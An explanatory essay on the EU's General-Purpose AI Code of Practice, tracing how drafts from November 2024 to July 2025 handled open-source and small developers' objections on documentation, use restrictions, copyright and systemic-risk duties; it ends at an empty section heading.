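# The objection that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI burdens open-source and small developers

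## What the AI Act requires of model providers, and who objected to the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for organisations that develop AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model developers, organised the work. Developers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

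During the drafting of the Code, open-source organisations, start-up associations and some of the world's largest technology companies all complained that it was too demanding. The complaint on behalf of open-source and small developers is that compliance takes lawyers and staff time, and a volunteer project or a start-up has little of either to spare. Size and openness are separate matters, and the AI Act treats them differently. A small company can keep its model closed, while Meta, a very large one, published the parameters of its Llama models for anyone to download. The Act had already exempted many open-source developers from some duties before drafting began.

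### The duties in the Act

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test: the model was trained with more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and can generate language, images or video. The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A developer can be a provider whether it charges for the model or gives it away, and wherever in the world it is based, as Osborne (2025) explains in the Linux Foundation Europe article *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

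Every provider has four main duties, set out in their current wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must draw up technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' notices opting their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

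Providers have heavier duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, on grounds that include the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to its published questions and answers.

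Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware behind it against attack. These duties are in addition to the four in Article 53.

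The 10^25 threshold does not depend on company size. The research group Epoch AI, quoted by Osborne, counted 25 models that had passed it by February 2025, including Mistral Large 2 from the French start-up Mistral AI.

### What the Act already exempted

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers from some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, so a model with downloadable weights does not qualify if its licence forbids modification. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. Osborne reads recital 103 as also denying the exemption to providers that charge for the model. The Commission later issued more detailed tests for a qualifying licence.

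| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Art. 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for downstream providers, Art. 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, Art. 54 | Lifted | Applies |
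| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity, Art. 55 | Never applied | Applies |

The legislators gave their reasons in the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles and guide their interpretation. In *Recital 102*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, they reasoned that openly licensed software and models can contribute to research, innovation and growth in the EU economy, and that developers who publish the weights, architecture and usage information already provide a high level of transparency. In *Recital 104*, reproduced by the European Commission, they added that an open licence does not necessarily reveal which data went into training or how the developer respected copyright. They therefore lifted the documentation duties, since an open release already provides much of that information, but kept the requirements for a copyright policy and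 a training summary. For models with systemic risk, they did not consider openness sufficient reason to lift any duty.

The exemption narrows the objection considerably. Developers who qualify cannot object that the law forces the Code's documentation measures on them, because the Act does not require that documentation from them. They can still object to the copyright measures and the training summary, although the template for the summary comes from the AI Office, not the Code. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so their developers can object to any part of the Code.

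Small companies received nothing comparable. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, compliance should take account of a provider's size, and SMEs should have simplified ways to comply without excessive cost. (An SME, a small or medium-sized enterprise, has fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet.) The recital exempts people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, and its call for simplification does not affect copyright law. The articles on model providers make little of this binding. Article 56(5) requires a code's performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity, but Article 53 does not mention size. An SME with a closed model owes all four duties, and whether it could meet them in a simplified way depended largely on what the drafters put in the Code.

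### How the Code came about

Article 56 of the Act instructed the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and set a deadline of 2 May 2025. Providers may rely on a code until European technical standards exist. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. A large company can pay lawyers to make that case, but the Code is probably cheaper for a small one, which is one reason its wording mattered to firms that were free to ignore it. Article 56 also lets a provider without a systemic-risk model sign up only to the Article 53 duties.

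The AI Office began with a public consultation, which received almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. It then appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists one group for transparency and copyright, and three for the assessment, technical mitigation and governance of systemic risk. Three of the four groups therefore worked on duties that would apply to only a few providers.

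The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs received 354 written submissions on it, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and provider workshops. The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025. The Commission said it contained "notable exemptions" for certain open-source models, in line with the Act, and that the chairs had worked to make it proportionate, including to the size of the provider. Both points restated what legislators had already decided or asked for.

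The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a deadline of 30 March for participants' responses. The final Code was due by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The final Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are open to all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number whose models carry systemic risk.

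### Who objected, and with what interest

The open-source objection predates the Code. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, six organisations signed EleutherAI's joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases language models, was run by volunteers for almost three years before it became a legal entity. The other signatories were Creative Commons, the dataset maker LAION, the advocacy group Open Future, and two companies: GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face, whose platform then hosted over 250,000 models. Hugging Face has a direct commercial stake in developers continuing to share models. It acknowledged this less directly in *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, where it credited its position to its community of developers.

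The paper's target was the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, which set duties for "foundation models", the term then in use. The signatories went through it clause by clause:

- A quality management system presupposes a finished product and dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology, and a typical volunteer project has neither the money nor the people.
- Developers who borrow computing clusters cannot measure the energy that training consumes, because only the operator of the cluster can.
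- The draft required someone to keep the documentation for ten years, and an informal collaboration may have nobody to whom that task could fall.
- Outside auditors are expensive, and open models already invite more scrutiny than closed ones.

The signatories proposed a tiered law, with baseline duties for all foundation models on the market and further duties only for those in commercial deployment or above some threshold. The final Act has roughly this structure. The signatories had included technical documentation in the baseline duties, but the Act is more lenient and exempts qualifying open-source models from it. They had also asked that sharing components in a public repository not bring developers under the Act at all, but the Act covers providers who give their models away.

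Start-up associations made a more general argument. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* called for less complexity and for legal clarity for companies that modify models. Its signatories included Danish Entrepreneurs and Startup Hungary, but also broad industry federations such as Germany's Bitkom and the Czech Confederation of Industry. In spring 2025 Allied for Startups also signed EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, alongside CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance, DOT Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council, trade bodies whose members include the largest technology companies. That letter placed the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments high on its list of burdens. Very few start-ups would have faced this requirement, because it applied to models with systemic risk.

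The signatories did not disclose their funding in either text. Their funding is a fair question, given the record of ACT | The App Association, another group that speaks for small software firms. ACT says it represents more than 5,000 app makers and device companies, but Apple supplied more than half of ACT's estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. ACT signed neither statement, and its funding proves nothing about Allied for Startups, but it does show that an association's name is poor evidence of whose burden it is concerned about.

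Large providers objected in much the same terms on their own behalf. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in the EU in a confidential lobby paper. Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the Act. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code.

### The complaint about privileged access

Meta's paper became public through Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that thought the Code was too weak. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025, reported that model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations, including SMEs and civil society groups, had no access to these workshops. In the ordinary meetings,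 they could not unmute themselves, and they submitted questions beforehand through an online platform where others could upvote them. The AI Office had promised all participants minutes of the provider workshops, but the investigation's sources said they never received them.

A Commission spokesperson quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's call for participants, which announced separate workshops for providers because they were the "main addressees" of the Code. That is a respectable reason, but the workshops still gave providers a separate channel. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber them, but the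 headcount is little evidence of who had access.

The two groups' other claims have weaker support. They relied partly on anonymous sources, and a draft's move towards what Google wanted does not show that the workshops caused it. Their follow-up complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned conflicts of interest among the consultants who supported the drafting, as *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June. Later that month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

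SMEs that built products on other companies' models were shut out of the provider workshops, and could reasonably feel that larger firms were negotiating the rules without them. But Hugging Face, the best-known advocate of open-source developers, was invited, which gave it access to the Code's chairs that most small companies lacked. Corporate Europe Observatory counted it, with OpenAI and Anthropic, among "start-ups" with multi-billion-dollar valuations and Big Tech funding.

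## The dispute over documentation, use restrictions and copyright, November 2024 to July 2025

Hugging Face used its access to comment in detail on the drafts and published its views on the first and third. Among the measures for all providers, it objected more to the burden of the copyright rules than to the documentation. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, focused on use restrictions.

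### Documentation

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed in a table the information that a provider should record about each model. The table covered the architecture, training process, data, computing power, energy consumption and tests. The AI Office and national authorities could request most of it, and downstream providers would receive a smaller part.

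In its comments on this draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face judged the requirements "generally headed in the right direction". It wanted more of the information made public, and wording better suited to models developed collaboratively in the open. In its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), the company also recalled the argument that some requirements were redundant for open-source models without systemic risk and could add administrative work. The legislators had used much the same reasoning when they wrote the open-source exemption.

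The first draft's transparency section quoted the documentation duties but did not mention the exemption for open-source models. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added it, quoting Article 53(2) and stating that the documentation measures did not apply to open-source models that met the article's conditions, unless those models carried systemic risk. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the same sentence. Hugging Face credited the third draft with addressing its concern, although the second had already done so.

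The sentence only restated the Act, but it was still useful to developers who wanted to sign. A signatory promises to carry out the Code's measures, so under the first draft an exempt developer might have promised documentation that the law did not require. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credited the final text with resolving a "longstanding uncertainty" for open-source developers, but the drafters had settled the principle seven months earlier. The European Commission (2025) left the harder question of which licences qualified to separate guidance.

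Small companies with closed models got no comparable relief, because the documentation measures in the second and third drafts contained no exception for SMEs. The second draft's table included fields for the hours of hardware time used in training, the energy consumed in megawatt-hours, the resulting emissions, and a description of all tests and their results. A provider that did not know its energy consumption could estimate it from the computing resources used. This partly addressed the complaint from 2023 that developers on borrowed computing clusters cannot measure their energy consumption.

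In the third draft, the chairs put the required information into a single Model Documentation Form and asked providers to keep old versions for ten years after withdrawing a model. In the final Code, the ten years run from the model's release on the market, which shortens the obligation for models that stay in use for long. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, providers must record everything the form requires but need not use the form itself. Other changes added work. For example, William Fry noted that the length set for describing the training process had doubled from 200 to 400 words.

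### Small companies that build on other people's models

Many small companies need documentation from model providers. *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, dates from the negotiations on the Act, before the Code was drafted. It argued that only a handful of companies could afford to develop the most advanced models, while potentially hundreds of smaller ones would build products on them. If the law put the duties on the smaller companies, they would face requirements they could not meet, because they had no access to the training data and could not write full technical documentation. The Alliance wanted the model providers to do a fair share of the work.

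The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a Munich non-profit that trains start-ups, SMEs and public bodies, applied this argument to the third draft. In *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* (2025), it objected that downstream providers would not receive information on architecture, data management and energy use under the new form. It feared that without this information, companies building high-risk AI systems might be unable to comply with the Act, which places the most duties on them. If trade secrets or security justified the omissions, the institute wanted the chairs to say so publicly.

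Hugging Face also thought the third draft had cut disclosure too far. Downstream providers would no longer receive information about the composition of the training data, which could have helped them check whether the data included questions from a test. Under the second draft, they would have received a general description of the training data. The company also regretted that only national authorities would receive information on energy use, certain evaluations and the handling of personal data, though the second draft had already reserved this information for them.

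Reducing the documentation required of a small model provider can therefore hurt a small customer, and if the Alliance was right about the numbers, there are many more customers than providers. This is a strong argument against shortening the documentation for everyone to help small businesses. It is a weaker argument against an exception for small providers alone, since large providers hold most of the information that downstream companies want. The Act's open-source exemption has the same trade-off. A start-up building on an exempt model can inspect and test the weights itself, but it has no right under the Code to the developer's test results or an account of the training data.

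The drafters sided with downstream companies on one point, the deadline for answering their requests. The third draft required providers to answer "in a timely manner". According to Freshfields, the final Code gives providers 14 days to supply additional information, barring exceptional circumstances, and requires the downstream company to explain why it needs the information. A fixed deadline helps a company with little bargaining power but adds to the burden on a small provider.

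### Restrictions on use

An acceptable use policy tells users what they may and may not do with a model. The first draft's documentation table required one with at least ten elements, including forbidden activities, an explanation of how the provider monitors use, criteria for closing users' accounts, and an acknowledgement that downstream providers had read and accepted the policy. These requirements suit a company that runs a model on its own servers, but a developer who publishes the weights has no accounts to close and cannot see what people do with their copies.

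The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* (2025) objects to requiring developers to forbid certain uses of their models, for two reasons. The first is that developers would have to choose between following the Code and being open source, because Rule 6 of the Open Source Definition, "No Discrimination Against Fields of Endeavor", guarantees that people may use the software for any purpose. Companies might then avoid open-source models because they would be unsure whether using them was lawful. The second is that the restrictions could not be enforced, since downstream users could remove or ignore them.

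The rule 6 objection was the stronger of the two. In the second draft, the drafters asked for a list of forbidden actions beyond the practices the Act prohibits, and a licence containing such a list would not be open source. The point about enforcement suggests that the restrictions would have been useless, but does not show that they would have been expensive.

The Open Source Initiative raised these concerns in the first round of comments and saw "no improvement" in the second draft. This was only partly fair, because the second draft had said that the documentation measures, including the acceptable use policy, did not apply to exempt open-source models. But the drafters had also added a copyright measure under which providers of all models were to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their acceptable use policy, terms and conditions or equivalent documents. COMMUNIA, an association that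 promotes the public domain, objected in its survey response to the AI Office, *WG 1* (2025), that open-source providers cannot impose such restrictions. The Open Source Initiative and like-minded organisations wrote a joint letter to the chairs.

The third draft contained two fixes. According to OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025), the first was in the transparency section, which now let a provider answer "none exists" when asked for its acceptable use policy. This changed little for exempt developers, who did not have to provide the documentation anyway, but it helped developers whose open-source models carried systemic risk.

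The second fix was a concession to providers of models under a free and open-source licence, who no longer had to prohibit infringing uses, even though the Act does not exempt such models from the copyright policy. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited the exemption to that prohibition and still required open-source developers to make reasonable efforts to stop their models from memorising protected works. OpenForum Europe quoted the exemption as if it covered the whole measure on infringing output.

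After these changes, the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) published a statement in April 2025 that still listed "disadvantageous implications" for providers of open-source models among the points needing further work.

In the final Code, the drafters replaced the complete exemption from the prohibition with a lighter duty. Providers of open-source models must alert users in the model's documentation that copyright-infringing uses are prohibited. According to the chapter published by the European Commission, this does not affect the free and open-source nature of the licence. Both Freshfields and William Fry described the warning as a new obligation for open-source models. The obligation is very small, since a developer could probably meet it with a sentence in the file that accompanies the weights. The objection based on rule 6 no longer applies, because the warning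 does not change the licence, and copyright law forbids infringement with or without the warning.

The Open Source Initiative did not want this relief to extend to every model with downloadable weights. In a May 2025 letter, it complained that a few very large companies called their models open source while restricting their use (Open Source Initiative, 2025). Its main example was Meta, which forbids using Llama models to train other AI systems.

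### Copyright policies

The second draft required a provider's copyright policy to cover every phase from data collection until the model's definitive withdrawal from the EU market. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this because it decides where to offer the model and can switch it off, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot recall the copies. COMMUNIA warned that the measure might be unworkable for open-source providers, since many other parties can copy and redistribute their models.

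According to COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), participants in the working group on the first draft pointed out that open-source projects typically lack a stable core group of maintainers. Without one, they said, a project could not run a long-term policy that included obligations for downstream use.

Copyright law also differs between member states, because EU copyright rules are mostly directives, which each state writes into its own national law. Under the final Code, signatories must verify that their copyright policy complies with a member state's version before they carry out any copyright-relevant act there. A large company can give this task to its lawyers. Hugging Face called the policy a "unique challenge" for organisations that release models for open-ended uses in many jurisdictions. After the first draft, it had recommended common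 guidance on what an acceptable policy contains, so that small developers would not each have to work it out.

This objection is less convincing for training than for use. A developer controls its own web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically), wherever people later run the model. The Code's measures on paywalls, pirate sites and opt-outs apply only to crawling that the provider does or commissions. Hugging Face welcomed the plan for EU resources and processes in this area, because clear rules save small developers legal costs and help them avoid accidental breaches. In the third draft, the drafters also removed the wording about withdrawal from the market.

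The measures on infringing output are harder for open developers to meet. The second draft required providers to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, which here means learning training examples so closely that the model reproduces them. The final Code requires them to implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards". A company that hosts its model can filter the output before users see it, but a developer of an open-weight model has to build the safeguards into the model itself, which users can then alter.

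COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the Act's copyright duty concerns the material that goes into a model, so measures on output had no place in the Code. It adds that similar output does not always infringe copyright, since the law permits uses such as quotation and parody. If COMMUNIA was right, the copyright measure that is hardest for open developers had no basis in the Act. But the drafters kept the measure, and their broader reading is defensible because Article 53(1)(c) refers to EU copyright law in general and mentions rightsholders' opt-outs only "in particular".

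COMMUNIA objected to a commitment to ensure lawful access to protected works, arguing that it went beyond EU law and would raise compliance costs. Rightsholders disliked the same measure because they thought its wording, "reasonable and proportionate efforts", would weaken their protection. The drafters replaced it with a narrower commitment not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers. But COMMUNIA wanted firmer commitments on opt-outs. Under the draft, providers had to obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, but only had to make best efforts to comply with other machine-readable signals. The final Code requires them to comply with other appropriate signals too, including those adopted by European or international standards bodies.

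### Checks on third-party datasets

Developers who lack the means to crawl the web often rely on datasets compiled by others. The first draft required providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for such data, and encouraged them to ask the supplier how it had respected opt-outs. This process suits a purchase from a commercial supplier better than a free download. Hugging Face objected to requirements that were "organizationally incompatible" with using or developing open datasets, on which smaller developers depend. COMMUNIA asked the drafters to exempt freely licensed datasets unless the provider had individually negotiated a contract.

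The second draft set different rules for private and public datasets. For private data, providers had to seek assurances from the supplier and check whether they were plausible. Where the assurances were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, providers had to assess compliance themselves using the dataset's description and random samples. COMMUNIA welcomed the change because it put the responsibility for public datasets on the model provider alone. This helped people who publish datasets but probably meant more work for small developers who trained on them.

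The drafters reduced the check sharply in the third draft. Providers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the supplier's website. The drafters removed the check in the final Code.

Removing the check on third-party data helped small developers more than any other change to the copyright chapter, because it saved them work on data they had not collected. But the final chapter specifies that copyright law still applies to material scraped by third parties, so a developer who skips the check may discover a problem only when a rightsholder complains. Rightsholders lost a safeguard, and William Fry called the deletion a "blind spot" because providers can now buy or license datasets without asking detailed questions about their origin.

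### Allowances for small companies

The drafters removed duties from the copyright section, but they also removed most of its explicit exceptions for SMEs. The table traces three commitments from the first draft to the final Code.

| Commitment | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit infringing output | SMEs exempt | SMEs included, but excused from documenting it | SMEs included | SMEs included, in proportion to size |
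| Check third-party datasets | SMEs included | SMEs included, but excused from documenting assessments | SMEs included, with a much smaller check | Removed for everyone |
| Let rightsholders lodge complaints | Optional for everyone | SMEs exempt | SMEs included | SMEs included |

The second draft contained the most exceptions. Each copyright measure had key performance indicators specifying the evidence a signatory should produce, and SMEs were exempt from seven of these indicators. Hugging Face pointed out that the third draft dropped these exceptions, and thought its unclear wording left SMEs in "a precarious legal position". The appliedAI Institute for Europe also noted that many of the concessions were gone.

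They were right about the text, but SMEs lost less than the number of deleted exceptions suggests. The drafters had abolished the indicators for everyone, so most of the exceptions were no longer needed. The clearest loss for SMEs was their exemption from having to set up a complaints procedure. The second draft had already ended their full exemption from the measures on infringing output.

Copyright lawyers saw a problem with the exceptions. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that they might become a loophole because so many AI companies are start-ups. An author whose work appears in a model's output suffers the same infringement whatever the developer's size. That is a good reason to hold small companies to the same copyright law, but a weaker reason to require the same paperwork from them.

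The drafters also narrowed the general principle that had replaced the exceptions. According to a recital in the third draft, compliance with all the copyright commitments should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacities. The corresponding recital in the final chapter covers only commitments "that require proportionate measures", and the word "proportionate" appears in only one commitment, on technical safeguards against infringing output. Small signatories therefore have the same commitments as the largest companies on crawling, opt-outs and complaints, although they need only deal with complaints "within a reasonable time".

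## The dispute over systemic-risk duties, November 2024 to July 2025

Hugging Face objected mainly to the Code's list of systemic risks, which providers of the most advanced models would have to assess. These duties are in the Safety and Security chapter, the longest of the three. A provider that signs the chapter writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept, tests each model before release, and reports the results to the AI Office. Because the list determines what the provider must test for, a risk that nobody knows how to measure can cost a developer much more to assess than one with established tests.

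### Hugging Face's argument

The first draft listed six types of risk: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In December 2024, Hugging Face argued that the list resembled the safety frameworks several large developers had already published. It understood why this would appeal to drafters who needed measures that developers might accept, since the largest developers would readily agree to keep working on their existing priorities.

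Hugging Face then argued that the list would favour well-resourced companies, even though the same duties applied to everyone. A large company can pay a team to invent its own tests, but a small or volunteer-run developer depends on methods that other researchers have published and checked. Hugging Face thought such methods could develop only where there was scientific consensus about the risk. Without that consensus, a small developer has few methods to use and cannot show that it has been diligent, while a large one can still produce results that look relevant.

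Hugging Face wanted the drafters to start from harms that related fields already had evidence for. Its examples included widespread outages caused by faulty AI-generated code, large breaches of personal data, and hackers using AI to search huge amounts of data for vulnerabilities. Independent researchers would lead the work on these risks, and developers would supply information about their models and apply the findings.

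The third draft cut the list to four risks. Hugging Face gave its verdict on each in March 2025:

- **Cyber offence** was by far the most concrete, with specific scenarios that developers could measure and mitigate. Testing might be too expensive for small developers at first, but experience showed that collaboration could bring the cost down.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** did not belong on the list yet. The company quoted a study of biological risks, which found that current models posed no immediate risk and that researchers needed better methods for studying future ones.
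- **Harmful manipulation** lacked convincing evidence that more capable models play a major role in problems such as online misinformation. Developers would also decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and "manipulation", despite their commercial interests.
- **Loss of control** was "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The supporting research came mainly from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful.

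As a fallback, Hugging Face proposed moving the last three risks to the draft's second list, at least until a review in two years. Providers had to address only those risks on that list that they could reasonably foresee their model posing. Large developers could continue their research on all three.

The claim that the list came from large laboratories is only partly right, because legislators had already mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control in Recital 110 of the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, also judged that the final chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". It cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed had disclosed substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

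The argument about diligence is stronger. In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, kept all four risks. For each one, a provider must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A small developer must therefore find a way to measure loss of control, the risk on which Hugging Face saw the least agreement. But the company exaggerated in calling this an "impossible challenge", because the chapter also allows qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical".

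The drafters did shorten the list, but not where Hugging Face wanted. They moved discrimination to the second list, although the company had considered it one of the two better-grounded risks. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wanted to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and thought that other laws dealt better with some of the rest. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as reported in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice...*

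### Small projects and the journal standard

CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, made a related argument about the first draft. It saw little clear evidence that current models added much to existing risks of cyberattacks or weapons development, and it found loss of control too vaguely defined. It argued that work on these risks might use up resources needed for better-evidenced risks, particularly at SMEs and at open-source projects with little money.

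This argument was more about priorities than the total burden. CDT Europe also wanted to broaden the definition of discrimination and add privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which could have left a small developer with a longer list of risks. In the final chapter, the drafters included most of these among the examples that providers must consider when looking for further risks.

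ACT | The App Association, an Apple-funded group that speaks for small software firms, objected to Measure II.4.5 of the third draft, which required evaluation results to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a scientific journal in the top quarter of its field. An SME without the expertise or money to meet this standard had to notify the AI Office and agree on an alternative.

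ACT doubted that many SMEs had the staff for such negotiations. The draft gave no examples of an acceptable alternative, and the AI Office, which was not yet fully operational, might decide similar cases differently. ACT asked for templates, checklists, requirements tiered by company size, and fixed deadlines for the AI Office.

Few of ACT's members were likely to need this exception, since app makers rarely train models with systemic risk. An SME could still be affected in principle, because a start-up with few staff and a low turnover qualified as one however much investor money it had to spend on computing. The criticism was sound for such a company, because it would have had to plan its evaluations without knowing what standard applied.

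The drafters removed both the journal standard and the negotiation from the final chapter. Evaluations must now give results that are accurate, reproducible by others, and a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Peer review is one way to show that results are reproducible, but the chapter does not require it.

The request for templates was also partly met. The third draft already contained an outline of a safety framework. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced a fuller example, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), whose headings match the chapter's. A template saves a small company some drafting, but the company still has to pay for the tests.

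### The drafters' replies

The drafters mainly replied that very few companies would face these duties. In an FAQ accompanying the third draft, they estimated 5 to 15 and said they intended a lighter process for newcomers with fewer resources. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had likewise stated that "a handful of companies" developed such models, and that training one above the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Hugging Face disagreed, arguing that smaller teams were increasingly reaching state-of-the-art performance, partly by building on openly available models.

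The chairs themselves doubted that the estimate would last. In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had assumed 5 to 15 providers because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. But the threshold is a fixed number, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Their best answer to small developers therefore depended on the Commission, which they urged to act, for example by updating the threshold or by giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

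The drafters also promised to take account of a provider's size. Hugging Face pointed out that the third draft mostly used "proportionate" in relation to the risk, not the developer. One recital called for more thorough measures where a provider lacked expertise, which could have meant more work for newcomers. The drafters dropped that wording from the final chapter. Under recital (h) of the final chapter, simplified compliance "should be possible as proportionate" for SMEs and small mid-caps, which have outgrown the SME definition but are still far smaller than large corporations. The table shows the specific allowances.

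| Duty | Larger providers | SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each model to the AI Office | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Oversight of systemic risk | A board committee or independent body | One member of the supervisory board may be enough |
| Checks on the provider's own process | An internal audit function or equivalent | Periodic review by the supervisory board |
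| Work with outside evaluators | Provider makes its own arrangements | Same duty, but the AI Office "may provide support or resources" |

These allowances reduce reporting and management work, but they do not let a small provider skip any of the four risks or run weaker tests. The chapter generally requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as methods that go beyond the practices accepted among providers of models with systemic risk. The largest laboratories are prominent in that group, so their practice helps set the standard for everyone else. A provider may use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

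Another reply was that companies could share the burden. Recital (e) acknowledges that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merit significant investment of time and resources", and recommends sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The third draft had gone further, requiring larger signatories to share tools and best practices where this was necessary for assessing or mitigating risk. SMEs only had to make best efforts to use them. Hugging Face still complained that the third draft discouraged the sharing of evaluation results and data, which the second draft had encouraged larger companies to publish.

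The final chapter does not require signatories to share tools. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. This was a loss for developers who depend on other people's methods, and it considerably weakens the drafters' reply.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the lack of evidence. Hugging Face thought research should come before a duty to assess. The drafters relied on the precautionary principle, which is particularly important, according to recital (g), where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Precaution is a good reason to test for severe harms before anyone has proved they will happen. But it does not determine who should pay to develop the tests, and Hugging Face's proposal for independent research could have served the same purpose at a lower cost to small developers.

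### Outside evaluators and similar models

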